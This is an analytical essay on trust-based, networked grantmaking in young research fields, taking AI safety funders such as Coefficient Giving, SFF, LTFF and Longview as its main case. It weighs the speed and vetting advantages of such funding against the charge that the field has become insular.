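# Funding young research fields through personal trust: speed and judgement against insularity, with AI safety as the main case

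## How networked funding works and who funds AI safety

Networked funding means choosing research grantees mainly through acquaintance, referral and personal judgement. It is most common in young fields, where only a few dozen people can tell a good proposal from a bad one and most of them already know each other. A trust network is a group of people who know one another's work and character well enough to vouch for one another. A funder who belongs to one can learn in a phone call what an outsider might need weeks to find out. In older fields, applicants mostly compete for grants, and specialists who are supposed to have no stake in the result score them.

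AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, developed through networked funding. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently, and American federal agencies showed little interest in it, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI. So AI safety organisations turned to private donors, many of them with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Transformer's own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

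### Four ways to choose a grantee

Funding methods differ in who decides, what the deciders know about the applicant, and what the applicant has to hand over.

A funder that uses a peer review panel relies on outside specialists to judge applications. Each applicant submits a full proposal with a work plan, a budget and a list of publications. Reviewers score the proposals, and a board funds the best until the money runs out. In principle the reviewers know applicants only through their proposals, and most agencies ask reviewers to step aside if they are friends or close collaborators of an applicant. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) works this way. At one meeting in 2026, its board considered 407 applications based on international reviews and approved 108, for a total of €45.6 million.

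In an open call judged by staff, the funder publishes what it is looking for, anyone may apply, and the funder's own employees decide without outside specialists. They rely on the application form and whatever they can find out afterwards. The form can be short. In 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The first application was meant to take under an hour, and applicants could expect a final decision within eight weeks.

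In regranting, a funder gives several people a budget each, and they make grants on their own judgement without having to persuade one another. Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, runs a regranting programme in public view. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders for people seeking money, describes grants there that go through in days. By Manifund's own count, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. A regrantor may have known the applicant for years or may have just found the project on the site. Either way, the applicant needs to supply little more than a description and the amount requested.

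In networked funding, the decision rests with a grantmaker, who investigates and recommends grants, usually with someone else's money. The grantmaker knows the applicant personally, or knows someone who does, and the applicant may write very little because other people supply the rest of the information. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, ran a programme that considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It explained on its *Grantmaking* page that it lacked the capacity to evaluate applications more widely. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, provided the programme's $12 million. Personal connections save work for whoever is deciding. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that someone he already knew was far less work to judge than a stranger, who was "literally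 a random person from the internet".

Few funders use only one method. An open call can end with staff phoning people they trust, and a regrantor is in effect a small networked funder with a budget cap. The important difference between methods is which information decides the grant. A science agency treats a reviewer's friendship with an applicant as a conflict of interest, since it could sway the decision. The friendship may also be a conflict of interest at a networked funder, but the funder uses it as a source of evidence.

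### The course of a grant

A researcher who wants $400,000 to run a team of three for a year may reach a grantmaker by answering a published call, being introduced by a colleague, or meeting the grantmaker at a workshop. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes what happens next, based on Hazell's two and a half years on the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving.

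The grantmaker reads the proposal and investigates, partly by looking at what the team would do, why it would matter, and whether the budget makes sense. The request can change a good deal at this stage. The grantmaker may ask for a larger budget for one line of work and a smaller one for another, suggest a hire the applicant had not considered, or make the second half of the money conditional on reaching a milestone.

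The grantmaker also assesses the applicant by ringing people who have supervised or worked alongside them, and gives most weight to those whose judgement has held up before. These calls can cover things that no proposal contains, such as whether the applicant finishes projects or falls out with colleagues. Hazell writes that good grantmakers can judge whether a particular team will carry out its plan successfully, and that grantmakers at different organisations advise one another on their decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving by the head of one of its AI teams, lists access to private information about grantees among the organisation's strengths. One well-placed referee may therefore affect several funders' decisions, and the applicant may never learn what the referee said.

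If the grantmaker is convinced, they write an internal memo recommending the grant to senior staff. The memo is as much advocacy as reporting. Hazell points out that a grant can look obvious to someone who has spent months in a corner of the field but not to a chief executive with a dozen other things to think about, so the grantmaker has to explain why it is worth making. The approver therefore knows the applicant mostly through the grantmaker's account.

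Coefficient Giving now involves fewer people in approving a grant than it used to. A typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one of its quickest cases, it approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Elsewhere, the donor makes the final decision. Even where the donor does not, their firm preferences can rule out a grant that the staff would have liked to make.

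When the money runs out and the researcher asks for more, the grantmaker can look at a year of the team's work, which is better evidence than a reference call. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opens a new investigation at every renewal. Grants can also grow at renewal. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given over the previous four.

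Investigators' time is the scarce resource. Hazell guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants. Hazell had regularly seen plausible proposals at Coefficient Giving turned down or left in a queue because no one had time to assess them properly. Reference calls are attractive partly because an hour with the right person can replace days of reading.

### Waiting for proposals and going out to find them

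In the process described so far, a researcher sends a proposal and the grantmaker judges it. Funders call this passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides that a project ought to exist, finds a person who could lead it, and proposes the idea to that person. Muehlhauser gives the sequence as finding a critical gap, headhunting a strong founder, and helping the founder start fast. Examples of the gaps include a credible scorecard of AI companies and additional specialised auditors from outside the companies.

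Coefficient Giving has shifted towards the active method, although it takes far more staff time per dollar granted. To free up staff, it closed an open call for proposals on AI governance. It reasoned that many important gaps had attracted no good applications and that, with powerful AI perhaps only a few years away, there was no time to wait for them. In September 2026 it began advertising for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious new safety initiatives, because it had concluded that many people, especially at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects.

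The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second of the field's older funders to give on a large scale. As far as Muehlhauser knows, it makes nearly all its grants in response to applications. In 2024, however, its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* introduced an Initiative Committee to make grants without receiving proposals.

The argument for waiting for applications is that they bring in projects the funder would not have thought to request. Starting from the funder's view of what should exist "works well for ideas already on someone's radar", according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The choice of method also determines how much personal connections matter. A stranger can submit an application but will find it much harder to get onto a headhunter's list, which begins with the names that the grantmaker and the grantmaker's contacts can think of. Those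 contacts grow with the job. Hazell spent about a third of working time on things other than grants, including introducing people to one another and passing on hiring leads.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, which dropped the name Open Philanthropy in late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which are often best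 guesses and count some money twice, imply that Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 per cent of what the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It invites a changing group of recommenders to rank the applicants, then uses a procedure called the S-process to simulate how the money would be divided. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports $19.86 million in recommended grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders arrived at $34.33 million the next year, well above the organisers' forecast of $10 million to $20 million. The estimate for 2026 is $20 million to $40 million.

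Any eligible organisation can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but getting evaluated depends largely on personal trust. To be sure of a place in a funding round, an applicant must first win a small advance called a speculation grant, which SFF says is awarded by "trusted individuals, chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an SFF Advisor". More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so applicants rarely get in by another route. The figure does not show how many applicants fail to win the advance.

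For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was where an individual with a small idea could ask for money. It began in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism and made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million. Most of its managers spent the bulk of their time on the kind of work they funded. They closed it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing team explained that its members had other work they thought more valuable, that many other funders had entered the field since 2017, and that some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risk for the host charity. They also preferred not to pass the name to their successors, because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

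About three-quarters of what remained, some $2.8 million, is going to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses SFF's S-process. The rest is seed money for a successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. Its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, and applications are always open. The LTFF's managers particularly wanted to preserve a place where people with early projects could apply "at any time, without needing an introduction".

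Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises donors who give more than $1 million a year, offering them research and grant recommendations. According to Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, these donors can pay the recommended organisations directly or contribute to funds that Longview manages. One of these funds, which is private, raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the AI safety money that Longview directed in 2025 at $60 million and extrapolates to about $350 million for 2026. Donors who rely on Longview in effect gain access to a trust network that would take them years to build alone.

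Some AI safety funding depends much less on personal acquaintance. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined those, and 60 won grants, about one in thirteen of the original applicants. The successful projects came from fields as varied as economics and learning theory. The total available is £27 million. The donors still overlap with the network, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and the partners include Anthropic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a fast-moving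 private fund. The programme differs from Coefficient Giving in how it selects projects, and its process takes longer. AISI launched it in July 2025 and announced the first grantees in February 2026.

£27 million is small next to the billion dollars that Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year, and much more private money may follow if the AI companies' stock-market listings go well, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Whether the same people should keep choosing grantees in this way depends on three questions. Do personal ties help grantmakers pick better research, or only more familiar researchers? Do people whose salaries depend on so small a circle suffer for disagreeing with it? And if the ties help while a field is small, how large can it grow before they do more harm than good?

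## The case for funding people the funder knows

The best-known defence of networked funding is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, written when he led Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means accepting many failed grants because the funder expects a few very large successes to produce most of the good. Most of the essay is about risk, and it first discusses friends about halfway through.

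Karnofsky explains his attitude to risk with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe grant. He then argues that risky grants will often do more good. Foundations need neither make a profit nor justify themselves to a wide public, so they can pay for work that governments and investors would find too early or too odd. Some such gifts have also had enormous effects. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

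A hits-based funder, in Karnofsky's view, should drop several habits that make sense elsewhere, such as requiring strong evidence or deferring to experts. Another is going to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. He used himself as the example. His interest in effective altruism had led him to make friends, and share a house, with people who had the same interest, and he valued some of their opinions more than almost anyone's. If he had asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would have lost those opinions. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

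1. A funder should choose the grants with the highest expected value, even if most of them will fail.
2. A very few grants will account for most of the good that the funder does.
3. Those few will mostly look unpromising to outsiders at the time, because an idea with strong evidence and expert support would probably have found money already.
4. The people likeliest to propose or recognise such grants know the field deeply and share the funder's values and way of reasoning. Many of them are the funder's friends.
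5. A rule against taking advice or applications from friends would therefore shut out some of the best grants.
6. Losing those grants would cost more than the rule could save by preventing bad ones.

So the funder should not have the rule.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, because someone could accept the first three and instead hold a lottery among strangers with strange ideas, or run an open call whose judges were told to take risks. Karnofsky looks to trusted peers because he thinks people come to appreciate an unpopular idea only through long study and many conversations, so a funder should either do that work or form a high-trust relationship with someone who has. His ideal grant goes to a person whose approach few others appreciate but who excites a trusted specialist on the funder's staff. This is plausible, but he has little history to support it, and he admits that he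 knows too little about the philanthropists behind past hits to say much about them with confidence. McCormick does fit, since the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger was advising her. The step also combines two qualifications, knowing the field and sharing the funder's outlook, though a well-informed critic has only the first and a housemate may have only the second.

The sixth step depends on whether projects run by the funder's friends succeed more often than others. In Karnofsky's example, a failed grant uses up $1 million that could have prevented 500 deaths, while a missed success means failing to prevent 5,000. That gap is a reason to take risks, but not in itself a reason to favour friends, because budgets are limited and a grant to a friend takes money from someone else's equally risky project. Suppose a funder makes 100 such grants and one in ten succeeds, preventing 50,000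 deaths. Giving only to friends would raise the total to 60,000 if 12 per cent of their projects succeeded, but lower it to 40,000 if affection led the funder to overrate them and only 8 per cent succeeded. Karnofsky concedes that friendship greatly raises the risk of misjudging a grant, and he pairs his argument with safeguards such as disclosing ties to whoever makes the decision, but he thinks the remaining risk is worth taking.

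### Vetting a friend costs less

Defenders of networked funding also have more practical arguments, and the simplest is about labour. Alex Altair's remark to Transformer about random people from the internet concerned hiring for a research team called Dovetail, but a grant to an individual is much like a hire. The funder pays someone to do work that nobody will closely supervise. The likeness is stronger if the funder follows Karnofsky's advice to back strong leaders with few or no conditions, because then the person is nearly all there is to assess.

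With a stranger, the grantmaker has to find out whether the applicant is honest and finishes things, as well as whether the idea is good. Most applicants are honest. Hazell met far less deception at Coefficient Giving than expected, but warns that there are some grifters and that grantmakers need to be able to spot them. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, adds that a funder who is easy to fool gives more people a reason to try. An applicant with a reputation to keep among the funder's friends has more to lose by lying.

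The saving matters most for small grants. Suppose that checking a stranger takes 20 hours of staff time and checking an acquaintance takes two, at $100 an hour. On a grant of $15,000, roughly the average at Manifund, the stranger's check costs 13 per cent of the grant and the acquaintance's about 1 per cent. On a grant of $1 million, both costs are negligible. This argument for relying on personal knowledge is therefore much stronger for seed grants to individuals than for grants to large organisations. A busy grantmaker may also drift towards familiar people without preferring them, even when strangers' proposals are just as good, because checking one stranger takes as long as checking ten acquaintances.

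Some of the work that funders save by relying on people they know was simply done earlier. A grantmaker who can settle a question with one phone call has usually spent years finding out whom to call, and Karnofsky acknowledges that building such relationships takes a great deal of effort. Working with someone for three years also gives a funder excellent evidence of whether they will deliver what they promise, but rather poor evidence of whether their theory is true.

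### Other funders' rejects

Private information also protects funders against adverse selection, in which less-informed funders tend to receive the applications that better-informed funders have turned down.

Suppose 100 projects apply for money and half of them are good. A first funder judges correctly four times out of five, so it funds 40 good projects and 10 bad ones. The 50 it rejects, 10 good and 40 bad, then apply to a second funder with the same skill, which funds 8 good projects and 8 bad ones. Half of the second funder's grants go to bad projects, compared with a fifth of the first's. The second funder's mistake is to judge each proposal as though nobody had already rejected it.

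Stein-Perlman describes a winner's curse in funding, named after the auction bidder who wins because everyone else thought the object was worth less. If others could have funded a project, a funder's money makes the difference only when none of them wanted to. Karnofsky raised the same worry in 2016, writing that a funder with a superficial understanding of a field risks being systematically biased towards projects that others have passed over for good reasons.

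*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives the fullest set of examples (longtermists give great weight to the far future). In one case, an academic asked for money to open up a new line of research in a subject that none of the LTFF's managers knew. Linch, then one of those managers, asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that the line was a common one. Another applicant sounded clever and had a promising plan, but the fund had paid for an earlier project by the same person and received neither results nor an explanation. A different funder had already rejected a third applicant and, when Linch asked, described serious doubts about the applicant's professional competence in a sensitive field. Rumours about a fourth led to an investigation that found problems of character or integrity bad enough to rule out a grant.

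Several private donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had paid for a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

The obvious remedy is to ask the other funders, as Stein-Perlman recommends, but they will not answer such questions from just anyone. Linch gives several reasons for keeping rejections private: some of the information came in confidence, writing it up takes time, publishing harsh judgements of individuals means attacking people with less power than the funder, and good applicants might stay away if they feared exposure. So the information passes only between people who trust each other to handle it discreetly. By August 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes for about a year, though data-protection rules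 kept them from doing so for most applications. Manifund, which was newer and quicker, had checked with other funders on about two of its first 20 grants.

Linch's cases don't show how often this matters, because Linch altered details and merged cases to protect the people involved, and chose them partly because they illustrated the danger. Linch says the usual reason for a rejection is that the likely results did not seem worth the money, which a second funder can often judge without help. A rejection is also weak evidence against a project if the first funder ran out of money or of staff to assess proposals, as has happened at Coefficient Giving. In the example of the 100 projects, rejections of that kind would leave more good projects among the unfunded ones.

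Private information can also be wrong. Linch once began to look into doubts about an applicant's history, then learned that another grantmaker had gone ahead with a grant, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true. In another case, the applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that the field had largely ignored. Linch consulted an acquaintance whom colleagues could vouch for, and who did not know the applicant's subfield but thought the published work lacked rigour by the standards of the wider discipline. That opinion may well have been right, but it came from one person, reached through a chain of introductions, and concerned the kind of outsider a network is worst placed to judge. A commenter on the post objected that funders should not share such judgements, because each funder ought to make up its own mind. Linch replied that funders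 should share evidence of bad character and expert opinion in unfamiliar fields, but should not tell each other that a proposal fell below their bar. Linch also accepted that well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Austin Chen of Manifund doubted that the problem deserved much effort. If early funding works like investing in start-ups, he suggested, what matters is catching the one enormous success, and 99 failures do no harm. Jeff Kaufman answered that an investor can lose only the stake, whereas a grant can do damage, for example by paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or by backing someone who handles dangerous information badly. Chen replied with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do little, so funding them all does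 about 600 units of net good. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all does about 1,000 units of net harm, and careful selection becomes essential. He thought the real world was closer to the first, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and the best often don't look good at the start.

Chen and Kaufman's disagreement exposes a tension in the case for personal trust. If Chen is right that failures are nearly harmless, a funder can give money to many strangers and has less need of confidential references. If Kaufman is right, references are very valuable, but the funder should worry more about failure than the term "hits-based" implies. A defender of personal trust can hold both views only by separating harmless failures from dangerous ones and using the network mainly to screen out the dangerous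 ones. Karnofsky leans that way when he tells funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best.

### Speed

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". He was talking about publication, but a researcher waiting for money has the same problem, because the model they proposed to study may be out of date before a panel decides. The gap between AISI's seven months and the 12 days of one of Coefficient Giving's quickest grants therefore matters.

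The most instructive example of fast funding is Fast Grants, a scheme set up in spring 2020 to pay scientists who wanted to study COVID-19. Many of them were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* names the founders as the economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in. Eight days after the announcement, the scheme had made 40 awards worth about $7 million and turned down nearly 4,000 applications, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, and by January 2022 all the money had gone out, to more than 260 projects, as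 Fortune (2023) reported.

The organisers of Fast Grants published an account of it in 2021 with a16z, a venture capital firm. They had raised more than $50 million. They made the first decisions in 48 hours and later ones in up to two weeks, whereas the US National Institutes of Health gives 200 to 600 days as typical for its own grants. In a survey of recipients, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The organisers were cautious about these answers, which came only from people who had received money. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would eventually have found funding elsewhere, and their best guess was that some important work had happened about six months sooner. They also accepted that Fast Grants had not affected the timing of vaccines, which mattered most.

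Fast Grants was an open call, although enthusiasts for networked funding like to cite it. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read more than 6,000 applications, most of them from people they had no reason to know. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, so each application got between four and eight minutes of reviewing in total. At least three reviewers looked at every project that won money, and strong support from one or two was enough. The speed came from a short form, a small group with authority to decide, and a willingness to make mistakes. Personal trust mattered more among the donors, several of whom gave seven-figure sums without ever speaking to the organisers.

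Coefficient Giving had a similar experience in 2025. Its technical AI safety team published a detailed request for proposals, changed its approval process to move faster, and more than tripled its giving, from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Neither case shows that a funder must know applicants to pay them quickly.

Fast Grants had an advantage that a young field lacks, because universities had in effect already done much of its vetting. It accepted only scientists who ran their own laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19. Reviewers gave no credit for an applicant's institution, yet a large share of the money went to the top 20 universities. This surprised the organisers, who had expected to do the most good elsewhere. In its early years, AI safety had almost no laboratory heads and few agreed credentials. A personal reference may have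 been the nearest substitute, and the argument from speed is stronger for that period than for one in which applicants have published work to show.

### The record that funders cite

Defenders also point to results, and Alexander Berger gives several in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2015 the organisation hired Lewis Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, to run its farm animal welfare programme, and publicly worried about his inexperience. Berger now credits the programme with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals. Small early grants to groups campaigning for more housing made Coefficient Giving the biggest funder of a movement that has since won important changes in New York and California.

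Berger's main example in AI safety is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when by his account the programme was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If even a modest part of that is due to the early money, the grant was very good value.

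Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes what appears to be the same grant, $250,000 in December 2019 for student education about global catastrophic risks. It supported Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and planned to add student research and a speaker series. The description does not mention a summer programme or AI. Open Philanthropy followed it with $1.5 million over two years for the Stanford initiative. Support for MATS under its own name began in November 2021, and Open Philanthropy then gave just over $1 million for the second cohort. By that point it had committed more than $2.7 million in total, part of it to work unrelated to MATS.

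The Stanford grant gives some support to Karnofsky's view. He advised funders to support capable people with few strings and let them find the good idea, and something like that happened at Stanford. Open Philanthropy also already supported the centre where both teachers were fellows, so it had an existing connection to them. But the grant is weak evidence that well-connected grantmakers can recognise a hit in advance, because nobody was choosing to fund MATS in December 2019.

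The programme's effect is also uncertain, since the alumni figure covers only people whom MATS admitted. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run it, wrote when the acceptance rate was about 15 per cent that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Some of them presumably entered the field anyway. Estimating what MATS adds would require comparing the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Kidd fairly notes in the programme's favour that the alternative for many applicants was to apply for money alone and move to a research hub. He also says that scholars who already had safety experience generally thought MATS much better than their other options, though these are the opinions of people who got in.

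Coefficient Giving and MATS have grown closer. Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff as a research manager in December 2025. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows can spend the fellowship as junior grantmakers on Coefficient Giving's team, helping to lead investigations. None of this is improper, but many of the people best placed to judge the programme have a stake in it.

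The larger difficulty is that defenders choose their examples of success after the fact. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that survivorship bias may affect his historical examples, but replies that he did not pick them from a huge field, because a list of the prominent philanthropists interested in farming or contraception at the time would have been fairly short. That reply doesn't account for obscure donors who backed a friend's unpopular idea and saw it come to nothing.

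Coefficient Giving could list its own failures, but outsiders see mostly successes, and only some of them. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe and that readers must settle for "trust me bro", though anyone seriously considering a career in grantmaking can ask for more evidence in private. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, especially in policy work, but it means that only people already inside the network can check the claim. In August 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with, so outsiders cannot compare how its grants to friends and to strangers turned out.

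Grantmakers get little feedback. Stein-Perlman admits to having no good feedback loops, presents many of the post's claims as reasoning rather than experience, and reports that almost all of their friends who are savvy about donations regret the ones they made until recently. Even complete records might not help much. Suppose that friends' projects succeed 12 per cent of the time and strangers' 10 per cent, the gap that was worth 10,000 lives in the earlier example. By the usual statistical standards, a funder would have to follow about 3,800 grants of each kind to have a good chance of noticing the difference, and the LTFF made only about 820 grants in nine years.

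## The charge that the network funds its own views

Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that his own method could leave many grant decisions to an insulated set of people who reinforce one another's views and seldom hear a good counterargument. Critics of AI safety funding think this has since happened. They call the field insular, meaning it draws its people, ideas and criticism mostly from itself.

Critics argue that funders hire, consult and fund people like themselves. Those people share assumptions about which dangers matter and how to study them, and the assumptions determine which proposals look promising. The people who win grants then advise the funders or go to work for them, and help to choose the next grantees. This doesn't require favouritism, because even a grantmaker who has never met the applicants and honestly tries to pick the best proposal will tend to pick one that fits what the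 grantmaker already believes. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### Whom the funders draw on

Social ties between funders and grantees are easy to document. Transformer traced the connections of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, set up that centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

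Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. The article argued instead that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings can mistake agreement for truth. Academics marry each other too, as the article admits, and a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade was likely to form a tight social circle. The article is also a small counterexample to its thesis, because it criticizes the network of Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving. But readers expect a news outlet to criticize, and researchers may feel less free to do so.

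The ties form early, because the largest funder also pays for much of the route into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member lists organisations that one of its teams has supported, including MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Constellation research centre and various university groups. A student could hear about AI risk, take career advice, train as a researcher and find office space entirely through organisations that share a funder.

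In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, tried to measure how alike the grantmakers were. He reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and a smaller funder, Macroscopic Ventures. To count as an expert in political advocacy, someone needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a position. One person clearly qualified, five were close calls, ten had a little experience, and fifteen came mainly from academic-style research.

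He then turned these into a ratio. He counted each close call as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each of the ten with a little experience as 15 per cent of an advocate. Three of those ten also counted as half a researcher. That made 5 advocates and 19 researchers, nearly four researchers for every advocate. He had already estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he concluded that funders were backing the kind of work they understood.

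The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls, some of which were jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, by 2.2 to one if all five are counted as advocates and by 8.6 to one if all five are counted as researchers. But a count of CVs does not measure decisions, and the two imbalances could have separate causes. The census covered only governance staff where it could and everyone involved in grants elsewhere, so some of the researchers presumably judge technical proposals, for which research is the right background. It also left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. Funders have other reasons to prefer research, too. When Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down, it said its bar for lobbying groups was especially high, partly because they get less favourable tax treatment, and it doubted CAIP's political skills. Longview and the LTFF had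 also rejected CAIP, so the author had a grievance as well as unusual knowledge. He sent a draft to all five funders, and several of them corrected errors. A better test would give the same applications to former lobbyists and former researchers and compare their scores.

More tellingly, he could find nobody working on AI safety grants who had been a grantmaker outside the EA movement, and only six people who had held any job at a mainstream charity. Because they learned grantmaking from one another, it is hard for them to notice what they never learned. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored every application against published criteria, as federal law required. When he asked one LTFF manager whether the fund had formal criteria, the manager replied that probably no functional fund in the world did.

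Hiring staff from outside the network would break this part of the chain, and funders had begun to do so by the time of the census. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert two months later. The author thought this was too little and too late. Programmes that take funding decisions away from the network's own staff, as AISI's Alignment Project does, would do more.

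### What insiders take for granted

Similar backgrounds matter only if they bring similar beliefs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) makes the fullest argument that they do. It treats AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. To explain how members keep the community going, it examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

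They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career after discussions on web forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By the end, the student's friends, job and evidence all come from the same community.

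This is an interpretive study of a single community. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups, such as the AI ethics researchers who study the harms AI already does. That was a reasonable way to get depth, but it means they cannot tell whether AI safety is more inward-looking than other fields, such as economics and physics, where many researchers would recognise the student's story.

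In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was putting large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund. Some of that money went to computer science professors outside the community, who used it to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and regarded it as an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed presents this as an example of the community's ideas spreading into the wider world, but it is also a case of a funder in the network paying people who did not share its assumptions.

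FTX went bankrupt later that year and the Future Fund closed. Ahmed had wondered whether the whole community might dissolve, but by 2024 thought it bigger than ever. If money sustained the shared beliefs, the loss of a major donor should have weakened them. This is a weak test because other donors remained, but it suggests that many people in the field hold its views for reasons other than their salaries.

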